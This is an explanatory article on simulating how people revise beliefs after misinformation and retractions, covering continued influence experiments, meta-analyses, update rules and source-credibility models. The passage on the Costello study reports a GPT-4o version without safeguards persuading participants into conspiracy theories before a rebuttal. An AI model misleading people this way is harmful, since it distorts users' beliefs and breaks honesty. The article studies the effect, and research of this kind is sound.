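# Simulating how people revise beliefs after misinformation: source credibility, cognitive bias and prior knowledge

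## False claims, retractions and the effect that simulations try to reproduce

A belief-updating simulation is a computer model of how people change their minds. The modeller gives a simulated person, or agent, a belief and an update rule for revising it after each message. The agent receives misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not the sender means to deceive) and corrections to it, and the program records the agent's belief after every message. Modellers use these simulations to work out how much of a false claim's effect a correction removes, and how far that depends on the speaker's credibility and the agent's biases and prior knowledge.

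A single run with one agent shows the method. Suppose the agent knows that a warehouse has burned down and assigns a 20% probability to gas cylinders having caused the fire. To keep the arithmetic easy, it follows a crude rule and moves its belief halfway towards whatever the newest message asserts. A report blaming gas cylinders moves the belief halfway from 20% to 100%, which brings it to 60%. A retraction, meaning a later message that the earlier claim was false or unfounded, then moves it halfway to zero, which brings it to 30%. The agent ends 10 percentage points above its starting point, even though the retraction was as forceful as the claim.

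People show a similar pattern, called the continued influence effect. A retracted claim still affects their judgments, compared with the judgments of people who never saw the claim. Psychologists have studied this for decades in experiments that follow the same order as the agent's run, with a claim, then a retraction, then a measurement. The effect is therefore a natural benchmark for a simulation. It is much harder to determine whether the half-step agent reaches 30% for anything like the reasons people do.

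Belief updating is also the most common type of misinformation simulation, by at least one count. *Frameworks, Modeling and Simulations of Misinformation and Disinformation* (Buitrago López, Pastor-Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2024) reviews 57 papers published up to 2023 and sorts their simulations by type. Of the 40 labels assigned (a few papers got two), 20 were for belief updating, 10 for tests of countermeasures, 9 for the spread of false content and 1 for a simulated bot attack. The review's definition of belief updating mentions source credibility, cognitive biases and prior knowledge as possible subjects of study, but much of the actual work is simpler. Eleven of the papers combine belief updating with a model borrowed from epidemiology. In both examples that the review describes, an agent is either susceptible, a believer or a fact-checker, and switches from one state to another.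 A final figure of 30% in such a model can only be the share of the population that believes a claim, not one agent's degree of belief.

The 50% figure comes from a fairly narrow sample. The reviewers searched only titles, for "misinformation" or "disinformation" together with a word like "model" or "framework", so they would have missed a paper on belief polarization that used neither term in its title. They also required a digital-media setting and excluded work on human memory and cognitive psychology. The simulations they catalogue and the experiments described below therefore belong to two mostly separate literatures, partly because of these selection criteria.

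### The warehouse fire

Many continued influence experiments derive from a warehouse fire story that the psychologists Johnson and Seifert used. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran it online with the original text. Participants read 15 short messages one at a time and could not go back. The first five report the fire, and the sixth contains the claim that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders played a part. After more details, some participants read a retraction from a police investigator at message 13, while others read that the injured firefighters had left hospital. One group read the retraction and then, at message 14, that the cause was arson instead.

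Participants then answer 14 questions. Six ask for inferences, such as why the fire spread so quickly or what might have caused the fumes. An answer to one of these scores 1 if it states or strongly implies that the paint or the cylinders caused or contributed to the fire, and 0 otherwise. An answer that says only that the shop contained many flammable things scores 0. Six more questions test memory for facts in the story, and the last two ask what message 13 said.

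Indirect measures matter because a reader who would mark the claim "false" may still use it to explain events. Other researchers measure this reliance with rating scales. Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, told readers that extreme weather had forced an airliner to land, later attributed the landing to mechanical failure, and then asked how strongly they agreed that the US should review its guidelines for flying in bad weather. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, interrupted 435 readers of a story about a polluted waterworks right after the claim and again right after the retraction to ask how they understood events so far. Such repeated questions are about as close as an experiment gets to the running record that a simulation keeps.

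In the warehouse rerun, participants who read a retraction mentioned the paint and cylinders less often than participants who didn't, so the retraction had some effect. The rerun doesn't show continued influence, because it had no comparison group that never saw the claim. Without one, nobody knows how often readers would have blamed gas cylinders anyway.

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, compared four versions of each news report: claim only, claim and correction, correction only, and neither. One report concerns a football club that has dropped its star winger. Two versions say he is believed to have failed a drug test, and the other two have a line about the expected crowd instead. Later in the report, the club's chairman either explains that a failed drug test was *not* the reason or says something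 bland about winning the title.

Using the correction-only condition as the baseline changes the measured continued influence. The half-step agent finishes at 60% after the claim alone, 30% after the claim and the retraction, 10% after the retraction alone, and 20% after neither. Continued influence is therefore 10 points when measured against the agent that saw nothing, and 20 points against the agent that saw only the retraction. Prike and colleagues use correction-only readers as the baseline when they test for continued influence, so a modeller who compares a simulation with their numbers has to do the same.

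### Forgetting, disbelief and backfire

Someone who has forgotten the retraction will also go on using the claim. The inference score can't tell that person from someone who remembers the retraction and uses the claim regardless, which is why experimenters ask about the retraction at the end. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given*, correction, reported the breakdown for a version of the warehouse story told in tweets. Of the participants who read a plain correction, 27% recalled it correctly and still blamed the paint or cylinders at least once. Across the groups that got some form of correction, only 13 to 20% failed to recall it. So forgetting accounts for some of the effect but plainly not for all of it. (Whether failures of memory at the moment of answering explain the rest is a live dispute among psychologists.)

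The proportion varies a lot, however. In their second experiment, 65% of the plain-correction group recalled the correction and used the claim anyway. With a new story of the same structure, about a van crash and a driver who had supposedly been drinking, the figure was 22%. Each group had only about 20 people, so neither percentage is very reliable on its own. Still, such a wide gap between two stories matched for length, order and placement of the retraction makes it hard to fit a simulation to a single continued influence effect.

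Disbelief is harder to separate out. A reader may remember the retraction but think it is a cover-up. The recall question doesn't detect this because it tests whether readers remember what the police investigator said, not whether they believed him. In one story used by Prike and colleagues, a football chairman denies that his star player failed a drug test. They dropped it from their second experiment because they thought it made readers sceptical of the correction. Trust in the retractor, the source of the retraction, does affect the result. When Hey and colleagues identified the retractor before the retraction, a more credible retractor left less continued influence. Some of what researchers score as continued influence may therefore come from readers not believing the correction, which is not obviously a mistake.

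A backfire effect is stronger than either, because the correction leaves people relying on the claim *more* than they would have without it. The half-step agent would have to finish above 60% after hearing both messages, or above 20% after hearing only the retraction. Prike and colleagues looked for backfire in people who learn of a claim only through its denial, where other researchers had found it in an earlier experiment. They mostly didn't find it in three experiments with 1,156 participants. Corrections did not backfire immediately, and after a week the data were about 12 times more likely if standalone corrections had no effect than if they had one. The evidence was mixed only in the third experiment, which used stories chosen to make readers doubt the correction. In ordinary continued influence, a correction works incompletely. A simulation whose agents routinely become *more* convinced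 after a retraction is reproducing a different effect, which experimenters have trouble finding.

### How large the effect is

The published average effect sizes differ widely and are reported in two units. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means in standard deviations, and *r* is a correlation. For two groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²), so when *r* is small, *d* is about twice as large.

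The meta-analysis *Debunking*, by Chan, Jones and colleagues, pooled 52 effects from 6,878 people. Misinformation had a very large effect on belief (*d* between 2.41 and 3.08), debunking had a large effect (1.14 to 1.33), and the influence of misinformation that persisted after debunking was also large (0.75 to 1.06). *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, by Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and estimated the remaining influence at *r* = –.05 (*p* = .045), equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10 in magnitude. The two meta-analyses nominally estimate the same remaining influence from samples of nearly the same size, but the first estimate is at least seven times the second.

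A third figure often appears beside them, but it measures how much a correction achieves rather than how much it leaves undone. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections shift belief in misinformation by *r* = .35 on average. The effect was larger for misinformation that experimenters had invented (*r* = .48) than for misinformation from the real world (*r* = .14). The warehouse fire story is invented, so a simulation tuned to it will probably make corrections look more powerful than they are against a rumour people have met before.

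Researchers currently disagree about whether corrections work against science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín, who both worked on *Debunking*, pooled 75 studies and found an average correction effect of *d* = 0.11, with a confidence interval from –0.04 to 0.26, so they could not rule out zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this null result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend it in their reply, where they describe a pool that mixes studies of belief updating, belief perseverance, debunking, correction and continued influence. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) uses this case to argue that such averages shouldn't be taken at face value at all, because the pools nearly always include badly designed or confounded studies. That seems right here, if only because "the effect of a correction" depends so much on the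 comparison group.

In the second experiment by Prike and colleagues, 604 participants gave ratings on 0–10 scales. Readers who had seen both the claim and its correction relied on the claim more than those who had seen only the correction (*d* = 0.37). A week later, the difference had fallen to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. Over that week, overall reliance on the claims rose and scores on the memory test fell from 9.6 to 5.5 out of 12. The gap apparently narrowed because the correction's effect had faded in both groups.

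Across these studies, uncorrected readers consistently rely on the claim most, corrected readers less, and readers who never saw it least. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, likewise reports that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. A simulation should reproduce the order of these three groups. Estimates of the size of the gap vary widely across meta-analyses, from a tenth of a standard deviation to a whole one.

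### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

Continued influence is much less reliable when the claim is about a person's character. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) showed participants 27 statements about a man named John, most of them mundane. Statement 13 was an accusation that he had slept with his best friend's wife (Experiment 1), kicked his dog in the head (Experiment 2) or cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree (Experiment 3). Some participants then read, at statement 19, that he had not done it. A control group read a neutral statement in place of the accusation. Each experiment had about 300 participants, who rated John's likability and answered inference questions once, at the end.

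When the accusation was not retracted, people judged John more negatively in all three experiments. A retraction fully reversed this effect in Experiments 1 and 3, but only partly in Experiment 2. Pooling the three experiments showed no clear remaining effect after a retraction on likability (–0.13, with an interval from –0.35 to 0.09) or on inferences (0.25, from –0.02 to 0.52). Equivalence tests on the two null results did not show that the effect was negligible.

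The likability results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Experiment 2, the accusation lowered John's likability by 1.51, and 0.31 of that drop remained after the retraction. In Experiment 1, the drop was 0.74 and 0.15 remained. About a fifth of the drop remained in both experiments, but a fifth of a small drop is hard to detect with 100 people per group. This pattern is only a hint, because none of the drop remained in Experiment 3, and on the inference questions the remaining share was 12% in Experiment 2 and 6% in Experiment 1. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* reports a similar result. Corrections reduced the impact of negative and positive misinformation equally, but only the negative misinformation still had an effect afterward, because it had moved people further to begin with.

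Mickelberg and colleagues had expected the fit between the accusation and the rest of the story to matter. In the warehouse fire story, retracting the claim about gas cylinders leaves the fire unexplained, and readers may keep relying on the claim to fill that gap. The researchers therefore gave each accusation a companion fact, such as a trip to the vet with an injured dog. In pilot ratings of how well the companion fact explained the accusation, the dog story scored lowest of the three (4.40 out of 7) and the tree story highest (5.60). Yet only the dog story showed continued influence, so fit, as the pilot measured it, doesn't seem to explain the difference.

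In earlier experiments, the same group asked participants to rate John repeatedly during the task and found no continued influence. They suspected that repeated rating makes people rely on whatever they read last. This matters for simulations because a program can record an agent's belief after every message without changing it, whereas asking people to report their beliefs may change their answers.

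Experiments with chatbots provide a striking apparent exception. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and then talked with a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Average belief started at 55 and rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory. The participants then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 below where it had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and ended 3.2 below the start. One participant who was unsure whether the government sprays chemtrails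 to control behaviour went from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then to 10 after the second.

This appears to be the reverse of continued influence, but the baseline is different. Costello and colleagues compared people with their own earlier ratings. They included no group without a conversation because earlier work had found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. That finding addresses the possibility that ratings would have drifted anyway, but it doesn't show where these people would have ended up if they had heard the rebuttal without first hearing the case for the conspiracy. The nearest comparison is the group whose chatbot argued against the theory from the start. Their belief fell by 12.1 points, to about 43, while the people who were first persuaded and then corrected ended at about 49. The two debunking conversations weren't the same, so the six-point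 gap is weak evidence, but it is in the direction that would be expected from continued influence.

The correction was also much stronger than a line from a police investigator, because it came immediately, in a conversation, and went through the false claims that the participant had just heard. This detailed rebuttal was probably what made it effective, since debunking works best when it explains why a claim is wrong, according to the psychologists' consensus statement. The admission of deceit probably didn't help, as Connor Desai and Reimers found that telling readers the warehouse claim had been a lie, or an honest error, made a correction no more effective than just calling it false. Nobody asked these participants again a week later, by which time the corrections in Prike and colleagues' experiment had lost much of their effect.

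Starting belief also matters. The half-step agent moves from a starting belief *b* to (1 + *b*)/2 after the claim and (1 + *b*)/4 after the retraction, so it ends above *b* only if *b* is below one third. If it starts at 20%, it shows continued influence. If it starts at 55%, like the average participant with a conspiracy theory, it rises to 77.5% and then falls to about 39%, well below where it began. Inference scores for invented stories hide this kind of drop. In the first experiment by Prike and colleagues, almost everyone who had never seen the claim scored zero, and a corrected reader can't score lower than that.

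## Update rules: how a simulated belief changes

The half-step rule in the warehouse example is a case of weighted averaging, one of four common families of update rule. The others are Bayes' theorem, bounded confidence, and a rule that Rabb, Cowen and colleagues introduced in *Cognitive cascades* (2022). Under that rule, an agent either adopts a message outright or keeps its old belief, and it is less likely to adopt messages further from that belief. Given the same false claim and retraction, the four kinds of rule can leave an agent's belief above, below or exactly at its starting point.

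Before picking a rule, a modeller has to decide how the agent stores a belief. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) list formats ranging from a yes or no, through survey scales with five or eleven points, to any number between 0 and 1. A belief can also be a probability, such as 0.30 that gas cylinders caused the fire, or a probability distribution, which lets two agents share a best guess but differ in how firmly they hold it. The format limits what a simulation can show. The midpoint of a scale can mean doubt or indifference, whereas a probability of 0.5 can only mean doubt. Scale values and probabilities can both be averaged, but Bayes' theorem makes sense only for probabilities.

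### Bayes' theorem

The theorem is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a source would blame gas cylinders 85% of the time if they caused the fire and 15% of the time if they didn't. These figures depend mostly on how reliable the agent thinks the source is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. An agent that gives the claim a probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Hearing the claim multiplies those odds by 5.67 to about 2.43, a probability of 0.71. A retraction of equal strength has the inverse ratio, 1/5.67, and returns the probability to 0.30.

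This agent needs figures for how often a source would say such a thing if the claim were true and if it were false, and it takes those figures at face value. Noor and Yang (2026) point out in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* that only the ratio of the two matters, so a message with probabilities of 8.5% and 1.5% should move the agent as far as one with 85% and 15%. People don't seem to update their beliefs this way. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed in which making a signal proportionally rarer changed average beliefs, even though the prior and the ratio stayed the same.

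Their explanation is that people aren't sure the stated figures are right. In their model, the agent puts a weight *τ* on the stated probabilities and 1 – *τ* on some alternative account of where the message came from, then applies Bayes' theorem to the mixture. If *τ* = 0.8 and the alternative is that the source is tossing a coin, the common message now moves the agent from 0.30 to 0.60, but the rare one moves it only to 0.39, because the rare message is much more likely under a coin toss than under the stated probabilities.

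### Weighted averaging

Averaging does away with all of this. A message has a position, and the agent moves part of the way towards it:

new belief = (1 – *w*) × old belief + *w* × message

With *w* = 0.5, a claim that counts as 1 and a retraction that counts as 0, a belief of 0.30 rises to 0.65 after the claim and falls to 0.325 after the retraction. In network simulations, the messages are usually other agents' opinions. Agents in the DeGroot model repeatedly average their own opinion with their neighbours', and they all eventually agree as long as a path of influence connects any two of them. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a permanent pull towards each agent's initial opinion, so disagreement can last.

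An agent that averages opinions moves furthest when it hears a claim far from its own belief. Cheng and Mei (2026), in *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics*, call this implication unrealistic and discuss the weighted median as an alternative. In their example, an agent gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to opinions of 0, 0.4 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the median is 0.4. If the highest opinion dropped from 1 to 0.5, the average would fall to 0.35 and the median would stay at 0.4. The median is less useful for a single claim, because an agent weighing one message against its own belief adopts the message completely if the message has more than half the weight, and otherwise doesn't move.

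Another oddity matters more for misinformation. An agent at 0.80 that hears from someone at 0.60 moves down to 0.70, even though the speaker also thinks the claim is probably true. A Bayesian agent that treats the same remark as evidence for the claim moves up. Starnini and colleagues call the first pattern assimilation and the second directional updating. They also show that the two can look identical, because when someone who leans against a claim hears a message in its favour, the belief rises under both patterns.

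### Bounded confidence

A bounded confidence agent averages only when the message is close enough to its current belief:

if |message – old belief| ≤ *ε*, new belief = (1 – *w*) × old belief + *w* × message; otherwise, new belief = old belief

Two versions of the bounded-confidence model dominate the literature. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, all agents update simultaneously, each moving to the average of the opinions within a threshold *ε* of its own. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, random pairs of agents meet and move their opinions towards each other if those opinions are already close enough.

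With *ε* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.5, an agent at 0.30 ignores the claim, which is 0.70 away, but accepts the retraction, which is 0.30 away, and drops to 0.15. An agent that starts at 0.60 accepts the claim, rises to 0.80 and then ignores the retraction. At this threshold, every agent ignores one of the two messages. For any agent to accept both, the threshold must be at least two-thirds.

These two agents can together produce the pattern seen in experiments where corrections partly work, because experimenters mostly report group averages. A group made up equally of the two agents averages 0.45 with no messages, 0.55 after the claim, and 0.475 after the claim and the retraction. This is the usual human ordering, even though no agent in the group has been partly corrected.

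The evidence that people have such thresholds is mixed. Among the experiments that Starnini and colleagues review, one by Chacoma and Zanette found that people who saw another person's answer most often kept their own, sometimes compromised and less often copied the other answer. Their choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, not the distance between their answers. In an experiment by Balietti and colleagues on wealth redistribution, people's opinions converged more when they felt close to the peer they were reading, which the reviewers count in favour of bounded confidence. But feeling close to someone isn't quite the same as having a similar opinion. Takács and colleagues showed participants opinions at various distances from their own and found that participants tended to move towards those opinions, with no reliable sign that anyone was driven away.

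### The same messages in different conditions

The three rules are easier to tell apart when each is run on several combinations of messages rather than one sequence. Every agent below starts with a belief of 0.30, which doesn't change if the agent receives no messages.

| Rule | Claim only | Claim, then retraction | Retraction only | Retraction, then claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem (ratio 5.67) | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
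| Weighted averaging (*w* = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.575 |
| Bounded confidence (*ε* = 0.5, *w* = 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

After the claim and the retraction, Bayes' theorem and averaging give almost the same answer, so data from that condition alone could hardly distinguish them. The other columns are more useful for telling the two rules apart.

The choice of baseline also reverses which agent shows more continued influence. Compared with an agent that heard nothing, the averaging agent shows a little (0.025) and the Bayesian agent shows none. Compared with an agent that heard only the retraction, the averaging agent shows 0.175 and the Bayesian agent shows 0.23. The Bayesian agent scores higher here even though it has completely undone the claim, because a retraction alone lowers its belief to 0.07. So a gap from the retraction-only baseline doesn't by itself prove that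 someone failed to discount the claim.

### Why order matters

Bayes' theorem gives 0.30 in either order because the agent multiplies its odds by both ratios, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. An averaging agent that has heard two messages holds a belief of

(1 – *w*)² × starting belief + *w*(1 – *w*) × first message + *w* × second message

The second message always counts for more than the first. Psychologists call this a recency effect; in a primacy effect, early evidence counts for more. Swapping the two messages changes the final belief by *w*² times the distance between them, or 0.25 in the example.

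Bounded confidence gives 0.15 in either order here, but an agent that starts at 0.50 ends at 0.75 if the claim comes first and at 0.25 if the retraction comes first. The first message moves the agent's belief out of range of the second, so this rule can produce a strong primacy effect.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn in which the order of evidence produced primacy effects in some cases and recency effects in others. The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) are closer to the case of a retraction. When pieces of evidence conflicted, the later one had more influence, and the effect grew as the two got further apart in value. The averaging formula predicts this pattern, and a claim and its retraction are about as far apart in value as two pieces of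 evidence can be. The effect persisted even after participants had training intended to help them understand the task.

An order effect doesn't reliably show which update rule produced it. Researchers often link primacy to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already believes. Yet the confirmation-bias rule in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) always produces recency, which the paper describes as rather counterintuitive. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) produces primacy with an agent that holds a set of priors and applies Bayes' theorem to only some of them after each message.

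The Bayesian result also depends on a condition that retractions arguably break. According to *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008), order does not matter because neither piece of information revises the other or makes it obsolete. Two independent witnesses to the fire meet this condition, but a police investigator who says the earlier report about gas cylinders was wrong does not, because his message is about the report as well as the fire. Giving the retraction a fixed ratio of 1/5.67 is a convenient simplification that treats him as one more witness who disagrees and leaves out that he is correcting the earlier report.

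### The cognitive cascade model

Rabb and colleagues wanted a rule for beliefs tied to a person's identity, such as whether COVID-19 is a hoax. Their agents hold a belief from 0 (strong disbelief) to 6 (strong belief), with 3 for uncertainty. When a message arrives at a distance of *d* points, the agent adopts it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*α*(*d* – *γ*)))

where *γ* is the distance at which the chance is one half and *α* sets how sharply it falls around that point. With the values they chose, *α* = 4 and *γ* = 2, an agent adopts a message one point away 98.2% of the time, two points away 50% of the time and three points away 1.8% of the time. Beyond that the chance is below 0.1%.

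This rule is a form of bounded confidence with a soft threshold, in which an agent adopts the message's position outright instead of moving part of the way towards it. The soft threshold allows repetition to have some effect. If an agent has a 1.8% chance of adopting such a message each time it hears one, it has a 60% chance of doing so at some point over 50 hearings.

The simulation has 500 agents, with starting beliefs spread evenly over the scale, and a single media institution that broadcasts for 100 time steps. Only agents who already share the institution's starting belief of 6 hear it directly. Any agent that adopts a message passes it on to its neighbours, who may adopt it in turn. Rabb and colleagues compared three schedules: a constant message of 6, a switch from 6 to 0 halfway through, and a message that started at 6 and dropped one point every ten steps until it reached 0.

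The constant message persuaded the agents who started at 4 or 5 and some of those who started at 3. The abrupt switch had the same effect in its first half but changed no agent's belief in its second. The gradual descent brought all the agents down to 0. These results held on four types of network, including one in which agents mostly knew others who agreed with them. Simpler rules, tested for comparison, produced different results. When every exposure had a flat 15% chance of success, the whole population adopted whatever belief the institution was broadcasting, even after an abrupt switch. When agents adopted a belief only if at least 35% of their neighbours held it, no beliefs changed on a random network.

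The result favouring gradual corrections is close to an assumption. Rabb and colleagues tried linear, threshold and logistic formulas, each with "gullible", "normal" and "stubborn" settings, and chose the stubborn logistic one partly because none of its agents at 6 moved after the abrupt switch. With the normal settings, some agents did move to 0. Gradual messaging helps only if people really do disregard messages far from their own beliefs. It would be pointless for averaging agents with *w* = 0.5, since ten messages of 0 take them from complete belief to less than 0.001. Rabb and colleagues say their findings broadly match US polls in which beliefs about COVID-19 hardly changed during 2020, but they hadn't fitted the model to data, and they decline to make policy recommendations.

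The abrupt correction also fails because of how the message spreads. When the institution switches to 0, its direct audience consists entirely of agents at 6, each with about a one in nine million chance of adopting the new message. None of them does, so none passes it on, and it never reaches the agents at 2, who would have adopted it half the time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of stubbornness from that of poor delivery, and a second institution with a sceptical audience might have given a different result.

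### What a fixed rule leaves out

In all four families, a message reaches the agent as a number. A one-line retraction and a long conversation that rebuts every false claim both count as 0, unless the modeller gives the conversation a larger *w* or a stronger likelihood ratio. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *SCIOMIND* that such rules, which usually average single numbers, miss the reasoning and persuasion involved in real changes of mind. This matters especially for corrections, because a modeller who sets *w* by hand has to know in advance how much a detailed rebuttal adds.

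The usual defense of simple rules is that they make causes traceable. Rabb and colleagues gave positive and negative influence equal weight to make their results "more easily analyzable", and a reader can indeed work out why the abrupt switch failed from the formula and the way the agents are connected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, noting that it becomes difficult to identify what drives a change of opinion when language models write the agents' side of an open-ended conversation.

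Their own system is a compromise. Language models supply the agents' reasoning, but beliefs (here on a scale from –1 to 1) follow a formula in the Friedkin–Johnsen tradition:

new belief = (1 – *ρ*) × [(1 – *λ*) × old belief + *λ* × social influence] + *ρ* × anchor

The anchor is a reference point derived from the agent's memories, *λ* is the agent's susceptibility to others, and *ρ* ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 depending on personality. To calculate social influence, the system multiplies each neighbour's opinion by a trust weight and by a similarity factor, which falls to zero for neighbours who are far away.

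Because the formula is explicit, anyone can check it by hand and find an artefact. The trust weights still add up to one after the similarity factor has cut some opinions to zero, so a neighbour whose opinion is too distant to matter counts as having a neutral opinion. For example, with no anchor and *λ* set to 0.5, an agent at 0.8 whose only neighbour is at –1 drops to 0.4, whereas a bounded confidence agent would ignore the neighbour and stay at 0.8. Such an artefact would be much harder to spot in transcripts of the agents' conversations.

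## Source credibility: how agents weigh who is speaking

The trust weight and the similarity factor in Yang and colleagues' formula represent two different reasons to listen to someone. Credibility is how trustworthy and expert a person judges a source to be, and people can find a political opponent credible on the cause of a fire. The cognitive cascade rule, by contrast, uses only the distance between message and belief, so a fire investigator and a passer-by who say the same thing have the same effect. A modeller can't use that rule to test whether a retraction would work better coming from a more trusted source.

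Credibility also differs from truth, because a credible source can be wrong. A simulation therefore needs one number for how often a source is right and another for how reliable the agent thinks it is. Popularity differs from both, because a thousand people can like a claim that they all got from the same place. Readers may still take likes as a sign of credibility, and *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) recommends further research on this possibility.

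A source can also have expertise, the ability to give accurate information, without trustworthiness, the willingness to give it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, use the example of a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but has a surplus to sell. Many models still combine both qualities into one number.

### The Bovens–Hartmann model

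In the warehouse example, the Bayesian agent simply had the figures of 85% and 15% for how often a source would blame gas cylinders. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann proposed a model that derives such figures from the agent's opinion of the source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out its two assumptions. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one asserts the claim with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth is. If the agent gives the source a probability *r* of being reliable, then

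P(report | claim true) = *r* + (1 – *r*)*a*

P(report | claim false) = (1 – *r*)*a*

With *r* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.5, these come to 0.85 and 0.15, so the agent's belief again rises from 0.30 to 0.71.

The same report changes the agent's opinion of the source:

new reliability = (prior belief × *r*) / (prior belief × *r* + (1 – *r*)*a*)

Here the agent's estimate that the source is reliable falls from 0.70 to 0.21/0.36, or 0.58. The agent initially gave a 30% chance that gas cylinders were to blame, so it expected a reliable source to blame them 30% of the time. It expected an unreliable source to do so 50% of the time, which makes the report more typical of an unreliable source. In general, an assertion raises the agent's estimate of the source's reliability if its prior belief in the claim is above *a* and lowers it if the belief is below *a*.

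Merdes and colleagues follow Bovens and Hartmann in setting *a* to 0.5 by default, but the choice greatly affects the results. If unreliable sources rarely mention gas cylinders (*a* = 0.2), the agent's belief rises to 0.84 and the source's reliability rises to 0.78. If they blame gas cylinders for nearly every fire (*a* = 0.9), belief reaches only 0.61 and reliability drops to 0.44. The assumption that unreliable sources answer at random is unrealistic, but Merdes and colleagues defend it as a minimal picture of a stranger, since an agent that knows nothing about how a source goes wrong can at least treat its errors as unrelated to the truth.

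### An expert who says something unbelievable

Suppose that a fire chief blames a meteorite. The agent starts out 90% sure that the chief is reliable and 1% sure that a meteorite was the cause. With *a* at 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 19, the highest so far. The agent's belief in the meteorite rises from 1% to 16%, and its belief that the chief is reliable falls from 90% to 15%.

The two results are close together for a reason. If the chief is reliable, the claim is certainly true. If the chief is unreliable, the report is worthless and the agent falls back on its prior belief. Hence

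new belief = new reliability + (1 – new reliability) × prior belief

and an agent can't go on thinking highly of the chief while rejecting the meteorite.

Losing 75 points of reliability over one remark seems excessive, and it results largely from the model's assumptions. A reliable source never makes an honest mistake in this model, so the agent cannot conclude that a good fire chief got one fire wrong. The default value of *a* also implies that an unreliable source would blame a meteorite half the time, which is absurd. If *a* is 0.02 instead, belief in the meteorite and the chief's reliability both end at 82%, because hardly anyone would then make such a claim unless it were true. Applying the default to every claim is therefore a substantial assumption when some claims are outlandish.

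People seem to revise their beliefs about both the claim and its source. Madsen and colleagues asked 100 participants to rate the chance of a UK stock market crash within six months, which averaged 32%, and the reliability of economists, which averaged 60%. Participants then read three economists' reports, one at a time, each predicting a crash. After the first report, they thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. As the other two agreed, the first economist's rating recovered, even though that economist had said nothing more. The Bovens–Hartmann formula gives the same pattern when it starts from the participants' averages with *a* at 0.5. The first economist's reliability goes from 0.60 to 0.49, then to 0.66 and 0.73. A second experiment with 100 new participants produced the same dip and recovery.

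The size of the changes fits the formula less well. In another scenario, biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants already considered 81% likely. The formula raises the first biologist's reliability from 0.73 to 0.84 after three reports, but in the first experiment the ratings barely changed. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, also argue that a source's reliability and the content of its message affect each other.

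Madsen and colleagues then told participants that the economists had all attended the same school. Belief in the crash fell, as did participants' ratings of the economists, and both fell further when the school had a bad reputation. Participants apparently understood that three people with the same training are weaker evidence than three independent witnesses. A simulation that only counts how many neighbours repeat a claim does not account for this.

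### Fixed and learned credibility

Jang (2024), in *Essays on the Source Credibility Evaluation and Political Belief Formation*, points out that the weights in DeGroot-style models are set outside the model and never change. A neighbour could forecast ten crashes that never happen and keep its full influence over the agent. A fixed likelihood ratio has the same drawback.

An agent that learns credibility needs something to check its sources against. Merdes and colleagues distinguish outcome-based from expectation-based learning. Outcome-based learning compares past reports with what happened, as when a pregnancy confirms a test result. Expectation-based learning, as in the Bovens–Hartmann formula, compares the report with what the agent currently believes. Expectation-based learning is often the only option available, but it lets an agent's mistaken beliefs affect whom it trusts. Suppose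 a fact-checker with a reliability of 0.7 denies that gas cylinders caused the fire. An agent that gave the gas-cylinder claim a 30% chance of being true raises the fact-checker's reliability to 0.77, while an agent that gave it a 90% chance lowers it to 0.32. Merdes and colleagues conclude from their simulations that neither of the two models they compare solves this problem, which is roughly how to learn whom to trust from testimony alone.

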